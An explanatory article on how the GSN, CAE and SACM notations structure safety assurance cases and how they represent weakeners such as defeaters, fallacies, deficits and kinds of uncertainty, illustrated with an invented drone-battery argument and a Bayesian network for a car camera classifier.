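# Assurance weakeners: how GSN, CAE and SACM represent doubt and uncertainty in safety cases

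## What is an assurance case, and how do GSN, CAE and SACM set one out?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some stated property. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. The argument starts from one broad claim, for instance that a signalling system is acceptably safe to operate on a certain railway line, and works down through narrower claims until each rests on something a reader can inspect, such as a test report or a hazard analysis. Anything that gives a reason to trust the argument less is called an assurance weakener. Most of the methods engineers use to record weakeners build on three existing ways of setting out the argument: Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), and the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM).

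Definitions of an assurance case differ mainly in what they make explicit. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club in England, ties the argument to "a defined application in a defined environment". A case for a drone that inspects crops therefore does not cover using the same drone above a city centre. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Assurance case*, requires a top-level claim, systematic argumentation, evidence and explicit assumptions. It sets no requirement on their quality, so a document can satisfy the standard without being persuasive.

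According to *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024), certification increasingly requires such a case in aviation, nuclear power, transport, healthcare and defence. In the typical project it describes, system engineers write the requirements, and safety engineers work out what could go wrong and derive further requirements that the designers must also meet. The assurance case refers to all of this material. Before certification, an evaluator, often independent of the project, assesses the case, and may have to assess it again when the design changes. The supplier of a system writes for the customer, and the operator writes for the regulator. The people who write a case therefore generally want it approved, and their readers include the people who decide whether to approve it.

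### Why the argument is not a proof

In a deductive step, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, observe that the steps in current assurance cases are often inductive, which means the narrower claims strongly support the broader one but do not guarantee it. A common pattern is to list the hazards, argue that the designers have dealt with each, and conclude that the system is safe. That follows only if the list is complete, and it may omit hazards that nobody thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby want case writers to close such gaps where they can, here with evidence that the list is complete. But even a case made up entirely of deductive steps would start from premises that are "reasonable or plausible" and not certain. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn the conclusion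 even if nobody made a mistake in logic.

An invented example makes this more concrete. A manufacturer claims that "the chance that this drone's battery runs out in flight is below 1 in 1,000", meaning the chance on any single flight. The evidence is a series of 3,000 test flights without one such event. (The drone, the manufacturer and the flights are all made up.)

How much is that evidence worth? Suppose that the true chance were exactly 1 in 1,000, and that the outcome of one flight had no bearing on the outcome of another. The probability of getting through 3,000 flights without an event would then be

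$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

and for any higher true chance it would be lower still. A drone that fails to meet the claim would therefore pass this test at most about one time in twenty. That is respectable support. It is still not proof, partly because one time in twenty is not never, and partly because the calculation takes for granted that customers' flights will carry the same risk as the test flights. No amount of arithmetic on the flight log can settle that.

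### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers used to write safety arguments in ordinary prose. In *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) write that the language was unclear and badly organised, that cross-references interrupted the main argument and, most importantly, that prose did not ensure that everyone involved understood the argument the same way. GSN, developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, was one response to these problems. Its early development drew substantially on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people argue in practice.

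A GSN diagram has six basic kinds of node. Three of them carry the main line of argument:

- A **goal** is a rectangle that contains a claim.
- A **strategy** is a parallelogram that describes how a group of narrower goals supports a broader one.
- A **solution** is a circle that contains a reference to an item of evidence. The name is slightly misleading, since a solution makes no claim of its own.

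The other three sit beside a goal or a strategy:

- A **context** node defines terms or limits the scope of a claim.
- An **assumption**, an oval with the letter A, is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support.
- A **justification**, an oval with the letter J, gives the author's reason for choosing a particular claim or approach.

Two kinds of arrow connect the nodes in GSN. SupportedBy, with a solid arrowhead, runs from a goal to whatever supports it, directly or through a strategy. InContextOf, with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself. A context or assumption applies to its own node and everything beneath it, so the author need not repeat it further down, but a justification applies only to its own node.

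When SupportedBy arrows show two goals supporting a third, SCSC reads this as an assertion that the truth of the two is sufficient to establish the third. Adding a strategy does not change this reading, because the strategy only describes the inference that the arrows together already represent. Taken literally, then, a GSN diagram presents every step as close to deductive, which is more than most authors could defend if Bloomfield and Rushby are right about current practice. SCSC adds that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, and that readers must judge for themselves whether the support is adequate.

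The drone argument needs only one rectangle, one circle and one arrow. A goal's text must be a full sentence and a solution's text must be a noun phrase, so the circle can contain "Log of 3,000 test flights" but not "No battery ran out in 3,000 test flights". The second is a claim about what the log contains, and a careful author might put it in a separate goal between the rectangle and the circle. That would also allow a strategy, such as "Argument from flight-test statistics". The shorter version has no place for a strategy, because a strategy can lead only to goals, not directly to a solution.

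### Claims, Arguments and Evidence

CAE, developed by the safety consultancy Adelard, has fewer parts than GSN. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes three kinds of node. A claim is a statement that can be assessed as true or false. An argument node describes how the author supports a claim, for example by considering the subsystems one at a time. An evidence node refers to the supporting material and usually summarises it. Definitions and scope, which have separate nodes in GSN, can go in the claim's text. The argument node is optional where the intended readers will find the step obvious, though Adelard recommends including it.

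The names of the links read upwards. In the summary by Selviandro, Hawkins and Habli in *A Visual Notation for the Representation of Assurance Cases using SACM*, evidence "is evidence for" a sub-claim, which "is a sub-claim of" an argument, which "supports" the claim above.

CAE also uses side-claims, which state the conditions under which a step in the argument holds. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from software testing. Three claims support the conclusion that a test process is sound: the means of judging the results is sound, the procedure is sound, and the software under test is the actual software. The side-claim is that nothing else could have spoiled the tests, and the three claims establish the conclusion only if it is true. Logically, the side-claim is another sub-claim and needs evidence like the rest, but it is drawn separately in the diagram because its role is to justify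 the step.

For the drone, an obvious side-claim would be "the test flights are representative of flights in service". The same sentence could appear in GSN as an assumption, but a GSN assumption is by definition unsubstantiated, whereas readers can expect a side-claim to be supported.

### Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

SACM began as a data format. The Object Management Group (OMG), a non-profit consortium that writes standards for the computer industry, publishes it as a metamodel, which formally defines the kinds of element a model may contain and how they may be linked. According to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2022), the aim is to let people exchange structured arguments between "diverse tools by different vendors". Wei, Kelly and colleagues found that several drawing tools had each defined their own metamodel for GSN, so a case from one tool might not import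 properly into another.

SACM 2.0 had no graphical symbols. Wei, Kelly and colleagues, who had helped to write it, thought building a model directly in SACM was tedious and error-prone, and advised people to draw the argument in GSN and convert it to SACM. OMG added symbols in version 2.1, which it adopted in 2020. Selviandro and colleagues, who designed the symbols, think their earlier absence was a major reason for SACM's slow uptake.

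The basic vocabulary will look familiar after GSN and CAE. A Claim is a proposition. An ArtifactReference points to a document or other item, and depending on the link it may serve either as evidence or as context. It can lead to a record of the item's version and date, and of who produced it and how. In GSN and CAE the evidence node is just text, and a reader has to go and find the document. The links are called asserted relationships:

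- AssertedInference connects one or more claims to the claim they support.
- AssertedEvidence connects an ArtifactReference to a claim.
- AssertedContext connects an element to the information or conditions that limit its meaning.

An author can explain a link by attaching an ArgumentReasoning element to it, which serves roughly the same purpose as a GSN strategy or a CAE argument node.

SACM calls its links "asserted" because OMG treats each one as a statement by the author that may be true or false, just as a claim may be. An author can therefore argue for a link, and a critic can dispute it while accepting the claims at both ends. OMG also separates representing an argument from evaluating it, and notes that a well-formed SACM model may contain invalid reasoning or false information.

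In a SACM diagram, a claim is a rectangle, which Selviandro and colleagues took from GSN so that existing users would recognise it. An ArtifactReference looks like a document with a small arrow in the corner. Evidence goes below the claim and context goes beside it. The direction of the arrows can confuse a reader who knows GSN. In OMG's drawings the arrow runs from the evidence up to the claim, while in GSN it runs from the claim down to the evidence, but the meaning is the same.

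### The drone argument in each notation

The table sets out the invented drone argument in its barest form.

| Part of the argument | GSN | CAE | SACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The chance that this drone's battery runs out in flight is below 1 in 1,000" | Goal | Claim | Claim |
| Log of 3,000 test flights without one such event | Solution | Evidence | ArtifactReference |
| Link between log and claim | SupportedBy, from goal to solution | From evidence to argument, and from argument to claim | AssertedEvidence, from reference to claim |
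| "So long a run without an event would be unlikely if the chance were 1 in 1,000 or more" | No place, unless the author adds a goal and a strategy | Argument | ArgumentReasoning, on the link |

None of these versions addresses whether the test flights resemble flights in service. The author could add a statement that they do, as an assumption in GSN, a side-claim in CAE, or a claim with the status "assumed" in SACM. In each notation, it would be one more statement on the manufacturer's side of the argument.

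Diagrams like these help people raise objections. SCSC gives the example of a control system with two protection systems, which the designers have assigned to different safety integrity levels (grades of how dependable a safety function has to be). A reader might reasonably ask whether anyone has shown that those levels suit the hazards, and the author could then add a justification to the diagram. But the question would not appear anywhere, so a later reader could not tell whether the justification answered a serious objection or was there from the start.

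With the drone, even that might be missing. A reviewer might ask whether any of the 3,000 flights took place in freezing weather, when batteries hold less usable charge, and be satisfied when an engineer finds several hundred such flights in the log. Or the engineer might have no answer, and a manager might approve the drone anyway. Or nobody might ask. The rectangle, the circle and the arrow between them would be the same in all three cases.

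## What counts as an assurance weakener?

Anything that lowers the justified confidence a reader has in an assurance case counts as a weakener. Examples include not knowing how the drone's battery behaves in freezing weather, a mistake in the manufacturer's statistics, and a customer's report of flat batteries. Engineers wrote about weakeners for years under other names, chiefly "assurance deficit", "defeater", "fallacy" and "doubt". These terms come from different fields and do not mean quite the same thing.

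### Deficits, defeaters, fallacies and doubts

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, use "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in the case, and compare such a gap to a blind spot. Suppose software must always return a value, and nobody has run the analysis that would reveal an infinite loop in the code. The analysis might support the argument by finding no loop, or provide counter-evidence by finding one. A deficit is therefore not evidence against the system, but a reviewer can use it to see where such evidence might turn up.

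Engineers can nearly always gather more evidence, so every real safety case has deficits. Hawkins and colleagues list four responses: change the design, restrict how people use the system, strengthen the safety argument with an independent source of evidence, or collect more evidence on the doubtful point. They would accept a remaining deficit if removing it would take more effort than the risk warrants. To judge that risk, they ask how likely it is that counter-evidence exists and how much of the safety argument depends on the point. The University of York's *Assurance deficits* adds that an operator can begin under restrictions and relax them as experience provides the missing evidence. For example, the drone's manufacturer might forbid flights below freezing for the first winter.

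"Defeater" comes from the philosophy of defeasible reasoning. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, write a typical step in an assurance case as

$$\text{if } E \text{ then (usually) } C \text{ unless } R, S, T, \ldots$$

where $E$ is the evidence, $C$ is the claim, and $R$, $S$ and $T$ are exceptions. Each exception is a defeater, which they define as "a source of doubt about the truth of a claim". The dots at the end are there because nobody can complete the list, just as no hazard analysis can be sure of finding every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same comparison, and conclude that the search for defeaters is as essential to evaluating a case as the search for hazards is to engineering a critical system.

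A fallacy is a mistake in reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, gives the example of an author who claims that the team has identified all credible hazards because there is no evidence of others, but doesn't mention that anyone looked for them. The conclusion would not be fallacious if the author could cite a thorough search that found nothing. Whether an argument contains a fallacy therefore depends on what its author has written down, so a safe system can have a fallacious safety case.

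The remaining two terms come from John Rushby. *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* distinguishes epistemic doubt, which is about how complete and accurate our knowledge of the system is, from logic doubt, which is about how accurately we reason from that knowledge. Rushby separates them because they need different remedies. In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby (2013) argues that proof-checking software can largely eliminate logic doubt, provided that every step of the argument is deductive. In an argument from a list of hazards, software can confirm that the conclusion follows if the list is complete, but only people who know the system can judge whether the list is complete.

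### The 2023 mapping study

In *A PRISMA-driven systematic mapping study on system assurance weakeners*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) grouped all these terms under "assurance weakener". They had noticed that some authors used "assurance deficit", "defeater" and "rebuttal" interchangeably, and wanted to give later researchers a consistent vocabulary. A mapping study finds and sorts the published work on a topic but does not test whether the methods in that work are any good.

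The team searched the databases Scopus, Google Scholar, IEEE Xplore, ACM and Engineering Village. Each search paired a term such as "safety case" with a term such as "defeaters", "fallacies", "epistemic uncertainty" or "doubt". The team did not use "weakener" as a search term. They then used the tool Connected Papers to find related work that the searches missed. They kept peer-reviewed publications in English from January 2012 to October 2023 and excluded papers that measured uncertainty without representing or reasoning about it in a model of the argument. That left 39 primary studies.

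A graduate student extracted data from all 39 studies. A faculty member did the same for a random 20, and they settled disagreements in meetings. Only the student extracted data from the other 19. The start date excluded the work on deficits by Hawkins and colleagues and the fallacy taxonomy of Greenwell and colleagues. Both came out before 2012, so the study could use them only as background.

Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues sorted the weakeners into four categories of uncertainty:

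- **Aleatory uncertainty** is variation inherent in what is modelled.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** is lack of knowledge about a model.
- **Ontological uncertainty** is the possibility that the model omits something relevant altogether.
- **Argument uncertainty** is doubt about whether the evidence and reasoning support the claim.

Most of the 39 studies dealt with argument uncertainty. The team put fallacies, logic doubt and defeaters in that category, and wrote that "a Logic doubt is also called a defeater". *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (Khakzad Shahandashti, 2024) again treats argument uncertainty and defeaters as the same thing. The different kinds of defeater make it doubtful that they are.

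### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock defined a defeater as information that can oblige someone to withdraw the conclusion of a defeasible argument. He distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. Goodenough and colleagues use both kinds and add a third, undermining defeaters, from later work by Henry Prakken. They illustrate all three with an argument adapted from Toulmin, that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

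- A **rebutting defeater** is a reason to think that the claim is false. Harry has renounced British citizenship.
- An **undermining defeater** is a reason to distrust the evidence or premises. Harry was really born in London.
- An **undercutting defeater** is a reason why the conclusion may fail even if the premises are true. Harry was born in Bermuda, but to two foreign parents who had not legally settled there.

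Of these, only the renunciation shows that Harry is not British. If he was born in London, he could well be British, and if his parents were foreign, he might have become a citizen later, after living in the United Kingdom. In both cases the conclusion may still be true, but the argument from Bermuda gives no good reason to believe it.

The drone argument can have one of each. Suppose that the following facts come to light after the manufacturer has drawn its diagram.

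**An operator's log shows 5 flat batteries in 1,000 flights.** This is a rebutting defeater, because it suggests that the chance is not below 1 in 1,000. If the true chance were exactly 1 in 1,000, and the flights were independent, the probability of five or more flat batteries would be

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{1000}{k}\,0.001^{k}\,0.999^{1000-k}\approx 0.004$$

and for any lower chance it would be smaller still. The operator would have to be very unlucky for the manufacturer's claim to be true.

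**The battery gauge was miscalibrated.** Software on the test drones filled in the manufacturer's log from the gauge, which read too high. If a drone came down with a flat battery while the gauge still showed 10 per cent, the software would have logged some other fault. This is an undermining defeater because it makes the log unreliable evidence of whether any battery ran out, without showing that one did.

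The manufacturer flew all 3,000 tests in mild weather, so the log might be completely accurate and still provide little evidence about winter flights. This is an undercutting defeater because it undermines the inference from the log to the claim.

The operator's log is a rebutting defeater under the definition given above, but not under the stricter one in Goodenough and colleagues, which requires the defeater to make the claim necessarily false. A flight log can hardly do that to a claim about probability. Pollock's wording, as they quote it, requires only that the defeater attack the conclusion. This looser definition seems better for safety work, because an engineer who required certainty before calling something counter-evidence would miss most of it.

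One defeater can also be evidence for another. The test log and the operator's log together cover 4,000 flights with five flat batteries. If every flight had carried the same risk, the probability of all five occurring in the operator's 1,000 flights would be about $(1/4)^5$, or roughly 1 in 1,000. That is hard to attribute to chance, so either the operator's flights differed from the tests in a way that matters or one of the logs is wrong. A reviewer who had only the rebutting defeater would therefore already have reason to look for something like the other two.

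The type of a weakener can also depend on how the argument is written. Suppose the manufacturer had drawn the argument in CAE and included the side-claim "the test flights are representative of flights in service". The mild weather, which undercuts the shorter argument, would then undermine the longer one, because it would be a reason to think that a stated premise is false. Rushby remarks in a footnote that these distinctions "are not sharp" and does not use them.

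Writers also use "rebut" and "undercut" differently. Bloomfield and Rushby call a claim undercut when the evidence is inadequate to justify the required confidence, which would cover both the gauge and the weather. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes a similar distinction between a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion, and an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt the claim. The GSN standard uses the words differently from both. A reader who sees "undercutting" in a safety case therefore has to find out which definition its author used.

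### Finer classifications

Several researchers have tried to classify defeaters more finely, usually in the hope that a reviewer could use the result as a checklist. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, started with five types, D1 to D5. They took these from Grigorova and Maibaum, who had drawn on the argumentation theorist Bart Verheij. D1 is an undermining defeater and D2 a rebutting one. The other three divide up undercutting:

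- **D3** attacks the validity of the inference rule, the general principle that is supposed to lead from the premises to the conclusion.
- **D4** attacks the connection between premises and conclusion. The premises are true and the rule is valid, but together they do not justify the claim, usually because the author has misused the rule.
- **D5** attacks the applicability of the rule.

The objection that long runs without failure are never evidence about future risk would be a D3. The objection about mild weather looks more like a D5, since the statistical rule is sound but applies only if test flights and customers' flights carry the same risk. But someone could equally argue that the manufacturer misused a valid rule, which would make it a D4.

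Jarzębowicz and Wardziński had the same trouble on a larger scale. They reviewed an assurance case for an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient. The safety part of the case had more than 600 elements, 96 of them claims. They planned for a reviewer to use the five types to guide the search for defeaters and to assign a type to each one found, but the reviewer soon found that unguided searching worked better. Assigning types was also difficult. A scenario in which a claim fails looks like counter-evidence (D2), but closer analysis may show that the inference rule was incomplete for that context (D5).

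The review produced 127 defeaters. This count is a poor guide to how many an average case contains, because the pump case was a research draft with some evidence deliberately missing. The checklist of 13 items that the two researchers built from their findings is more useful. The items fall into three groups, according to whether the problem lies in the inference rule (about half of the defeaters), in the premises (44 per cent) or in the context (6 per cent). The most common item was an inference rule that did not specify everything the premises had to cover. The checklist has no group for rebutting defeaters, and counter-evidence appears only within one of the inference items, as something the rule left out.

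The two researchers drew their arguments in Trust Case Language (TCL), a notation from Gdańsk University of Technology that is similar to GSN and CAE. For each step in an argument, they added a rationale explaining why the premises justify the claim, and beneath the rationale they placed further claims that answer the defeaters. For instance, if a reviewer suspected that a test report was wrong, the author could add a claim that the testing process was reliable. The diagram does not show which of the five types a defeater belongs to.

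Greenwell and colleagues classified fallacies instead. They first had two reviewers read three industrial safety cases, including one for a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace. In that safety case, one reviewer marked 15 fallacies and the other marked 18, but only four were the same. They differed partly because one reviewer stopped marking a mistake that kept recurring. But they also chose different passages when both objected to ambiguous language.

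The team then compared five general lists of fallacies, removed fallacies unlikely to occur in a safety case, such as threats and appeals to emotion, and arrived at 33 fallacies in eight groups. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues report seven groups because they leave out anecdotal arguments, in which a claim holds in some circumstances but the author does not show that it holds generally. The other seven groups cover circular reasoning, irrelevant material that distracts the reader, appeals to the wrong authorities or comparisons, mistakes in statistics and probability, unsupported claims, gaps where the argument needs more evidence, and misleading language.

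Greenwell and colleagues first used three broader groups from the logician T. Edward Damer. Fallacies of relevance use premises that have no bearing on the claim, fallacies of acceptability use faulty inferences, and fallacies of sufficiency provide too little evidence. The team dropped these groups, partly because a reviewer would need to know what was wrong with an argument before choosing a group. An author could also often repair a supposed fault of relevance or acceptability by adding evidence, which made it look more like a fault of sufficiency.

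Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, nevertheless returned to relevance, acceptability and sufficiency when they subdivided fallacies. For them, fallacies are only one of seven categories of defeater:

- **Logical fallacies** are flaws in the reasoning.
- **Contextual defeaters** arise when conditions in operation differ from what the case assumes, as when strong wind drains a battery faster than expected.
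- **Evidence validity defeaters** make the evidence less trustworthy or complete, as when tests of a drone's maximum wind speed left out turbulent winds.
- **Requirements engineering defeaters** are missing, incorrect, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent requirements.
- **Structural defeaters** are weaknesses in the design, such as the lack of a backup transmitter.
- **Adversarial defeaters** come from deliberate acts, such as jamming a drone's communications.
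- **Uncertainty defeaters** come from gaps in knowledge, randomness or risks that nobody has anticipated.

The search behind this list covered literature from 2004 to 2024, but many of the papers contained only part of an assurance case and no defeaters. Gohar and colleagues ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including arguments they had developed themselves for small drones. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that the categories overlap. A different six arguments might well have led to different categories.

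The table applies each scheme to the three drone defeaters.

| Defeater | Kind | D1 to D5 | Nearest of the 33 fallacies | Nearest of the seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's log with 5 flat batteries in 1,000 flights | Rebutting | D2 | Ignoring available counter-evidence, if the manufacturer knew of the log | Logical fallacy, on the same condition |
| Miscalibrated gauge | Undermining | D1 | None | Evidence validity |
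| Tests only in mild weather | Undercutting | D5, or perhaps D4 | Unrepresentative sample | Evidence validity |

The faulty gauge matches no fallacy because the manufacturer reasoned correctly from bad data. The seven categories group the gauge with the weather because both concern the tests, even though the gauge makes the log wrong and the weather makes an accurate log irrelevant. If the faulty gauge were on a customer's drone instead of a test drone, it would be a contextual defeater. D1 to D5 record which part of the argument is under attack, while the seven categories mostly record where the problem came from, and a reviewer would want to know both.

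### Do weakeners have anything in common?

If a fallacy, a missing test and natural variation have anything in common, it is their effect on the reader's confidence. A fallacy is a fault in an argument, a missing test is a gap in somebody's knowledge, and natural variation is a fact about the world. For example, two batteries from the same batch will hold slightly different charges however carefully anyone studies them.

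Variation may not always weaken a safety case. The manufacturer claims that the chance of a flat battery is below 1 in 1,000, which already allows for variation in the batteries. A reader who learns that the batteries vary has no new reason to doubt the claim. If they vary more than the manufacturer assumed, there is a reason for doubt, but it is the mistaken assumption that weakens the case. Variation does count directly against a claim that does not allow for it, such as "the battery never runs out in flight".

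The mapping study obscures this point by giving an overdose from an infusion pump as an example of aleatory uncertainty. An overdose could harm a patient, but it weakens the assurance case only if the case omits it or understates how often it happens. The same applies to some of the defeaters in Gohar and colleagues' paper, such as a battery that comes loose in flight. If the manufacturer has shown that a latch makes this sufficiently unlikely, the case already addresses the hazard, and the hazard is no reason to trust the case less.

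The term "weakener" is still useful for searching the literature and for asking whether a notation can represent doubt at all. But it groups problems by the trouble they cause and doesn't tell an engineer what to do about them. Rewriting the argument may fix a fallacy, but finding out how the battery performs in the cold requires cold-weather flights or some other source of information. Neither remedy will reduce the variation between batteries.

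Equating logic doubt with defeaters causes a more serious problem, because Rushby defines logic doubt as doubt about the reasoning alone. The miscalibrated gauge casts doubt on what the manufacturer knows, so it raises epistemic doubt. The mild weather would also raise epistemic doubt if the argument were written as Rushby wants, with every step deductive and everything it depends on stated. "The test flights are representative" would then be a premise, and doubt about a premise is epistemic. Consistent with this, Rushby attaches defeaters to premises, as in "absent a defeater about flying, birds can fly", and a reviewer switches on the defeater to see which conclusions are lost. The mapping study therefore counts as argument uncertainty much that Rushby would call epistemic doubt, and its finding that most research concerns argument uncertainty partly reflects that classification.

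Researchers also disagree about whether a defeater is an uncertainty at all. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues make defeaters part of one category of uncertainty, while Gohar and colleagues make uncertainty one category of defeater. Pollock's definition suggests that neither arrangement is quite right, because it makes a defeater a piece of information. For example, everyone may be certain that the manufacturer's test flights took place only in mild weather, and that fact is their reason for being uncertain about how the battery performs in the cold.

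A defeater also differs from a deficit, which is defined as a gap in knowledge. The operator's log, for example, lowers confidence by adding to what everyone knows. Goodenough and colleagues still call every uneliminated defeater an assurance deficit, which is convenient for counting open doubts. But if a claim is marked only "uncertain", the next reader will not know whether to look for evidence or deal with evidence that somebody has already found.

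### Is a refuted defeater still a weakener?

Suppose an engineer shows that the log is wrong about the weather, and that several hundred of the test flights took place below freezing. The defeater is false, so it no longer lowers justified confidence and, by definition, is no longer a weakener. If anything, the case is stronger than before anyone raised the doubt. Goodenough and colleagues base their account of confidence on the idea that belief in a claim becomes better justified as people identify reasons to doubt it and eliminate them.

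*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly states that a defeater "need no longer be considered" in assessing the argument once the safety team has refuted it. A case remains incomplete until the team has either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt, meaning one that remains and that the team openly tolerates. An accepted doubt, unlike a refuted one, is still a weakener, because accepting it does not fix the underlying problem.

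A defeater can also become irrelevant while still being true. Goodenough and colleagues consider a system that sometimes fails at low temperatures. Its makers can fix it or narrow the claim to say that it works reliably above freezing. The drone's manufacturer could likewise limit its claim to flights in mild weather. All the tests would still have taken place in such weather, but that would no longer be a reason to doubt the claim.

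None of these cases is a reason to delete the defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and sets out 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, including the reasons for dismissing a defeater, its current status, and the events that should prompt someone to review it. The paper finds that existing practice is inconsistent across notations. It argues that a rejected challenge can be as informative as an accepted one, because an auditor cannot otherwise tell how hard anyone tried to find fault with the case.

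A refutation may also not last. If the manufacturer later changes its battery supplier, the several hundred freezing flights will show only how the old cells behaved. That reopens the doubt about cold weather, and an engineer updating the case will need to know that the refutation depended on the old cells.

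## How do aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty differ?

Aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty are three ways in which a model can fail to predict what a system will do. Gansch and Adee proposed the scheme in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2020) for engineers who develop automated cars, and the 2023 mapping study drew on it. In their paper, a model is anything people use to predict a system's behaviour, such as a set of equations or a diagram of possible failures.

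In this scheme, aleatory uncertainty lies within a probabilistic model, which gives the probability of each outcome but doesn't predict which one will occur. Epistemic uncertainty is what the modeller knows they don't know about the model, such as the exact value of a parameter. Ontological uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out.

Gansch and Adee illustrate the three kinds of uncertainty with an imaginary universe of two planets. An astronomer who records the planets' positions many times can estimate how likely each is to be in a given region. A planet's position at a particular moment is an aleatory uncertainty. The estimates will differ a little from the true probabilities, and this epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the astronomer makes more observations. One day the planets stray from their predicted paths because of a third planet. The possibility of such a planet had been an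 ontological uncertainty, and the astronomer now has to rebuild the model to include it.

A second astronomer could use Newton's laws to calculate exactly where the same two planets will be, with no randomness. Aleatory uncertainty therefore depends partly on which model someone chooses.

### The drone's battery

The energy that the invented drone needs varies from flight to flight. Suppose that the manufacturer measures it as a percentage of a full charge and models it as a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12.5. The battery runs out if a flight needs more than 100, which is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability is

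$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{100-60}{12.5}\right)=1-\Phi(3.2)\approx 0.0007$$

This is below the 1 in 1,000 that the manufacturer claims. The variation is aleatory because, even with an exactly correct model, nobody can predict on which flights the battery will run out.

However, the mean of 60 is an estimate. If the true mean were 62, the probability would be about 0.0012 and the claim would be false. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a structure whose strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and whose load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. Its failure probability is 0.0027, but if all four figures are estimates, that probability is uncertain too.

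The test flights provide a limit that does not depend on the normal distribution. With a true chance of 1 in 1,000, a clean run of 3,000 independent flights had a probability of about 5 per cent. The chance $p$ that makes it exactly 5 per cent is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.000998$$

Statisticians call this a 95 per cent upper bound. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the drone meets the claim, because that probability would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the tests.

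The manufacturer has done barely enough testing, since 2,994 flights would have been too few to bring the bound below 1 in 1,000. The true chance could be 1 in 1,100 or 1 in a million, and the log is little help in choosing between them. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. After 30,000 flights with no flat battery, the bound would be about 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that nobody at the manufacturer has thought about ice. Ice on a wing adds weight and disturbs the airflow, so the motors draw more power. None of the test flights encountered ice, but 1 in 100 of a customer's flights does, and the battery runs out on half of those. The chance of a flat battery from ice alone is then $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$ per flight, which is five times what the manufacturer claims and matches the operator's log of 5 flat batteries in 1,000 flights. The bound is still 0.000998, because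 it is calculated only from the number of test flights and the number of failures.

Fauriat (2026) argues in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that this is true of quantitative methods generally. A model's error bars do not widen to account for what the model leaves out, because they are calculated within the model.

The bound can still cover causes that nobody has thought of, provided they were present in the tests, so making the tests resemble real use gives some protection against them. If the manufacturer had picked its 3,000 flights at random from its customers' flights, about 30 would have met ice and about 15 batteries would have run out. The engineers might not have known why, but they would have seen failures in the log.

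### A network for a car's camera

Gansch and Adee show how an engineer might include all three kinds of uncertainty in one safety analysis. Their example is a camera with a machine-learning classifier, which its developers expect to encounter only cars and pedestrians. They represent this system with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another.

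The first node represents the actual object in front of the camera. The object has a probability of 0.6 of being a car, 0.3 of being a pedestrian and 0.1 of being "unknown", meaning anything else. Gansch and Adee treat the spread of probability over these states as aleatory uncertainty, and include the unknown state to represent ontological uncertainty.

The second node is the classifier's output, which depends on the first. Each row of the table gives the probability of each possible output for one type of object.

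| Real object | Probability of meeting it | Output "car" | Output "pedestrian" | Car or pedestrian | Output "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Unknown | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The "car or pedestrian" column represents epistemic uncertainty about how well the classifier performs, not an output the classifier can give. It comes from evidence theory, a relative of probability theory in which an analyst can assign probability to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. For a real pedestrian, the developers assign 0.005 to "car" and a further 0.05 to "car or pedestrian", so the chance that the classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a car is between 0.005 and 0.055. With an ordinary table of probabilities, they would have had to pick one number.

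The network also combines the rows. The probability that the classifier outputs "none" when there is an object in front of it is

$$0.6\times0.045+0.3\times0.045+0.1\times0.7=0.1105$$

The unknown objects contribute 0.07 of this. They are only a tenth of what the camera meets, but they make up about 63 per cent of what it misses. (The last row of the published table adds up to 0.9 instead of 1, probably by mistake. If the missing tenth belongs under "none", the share is 66 per cent.)

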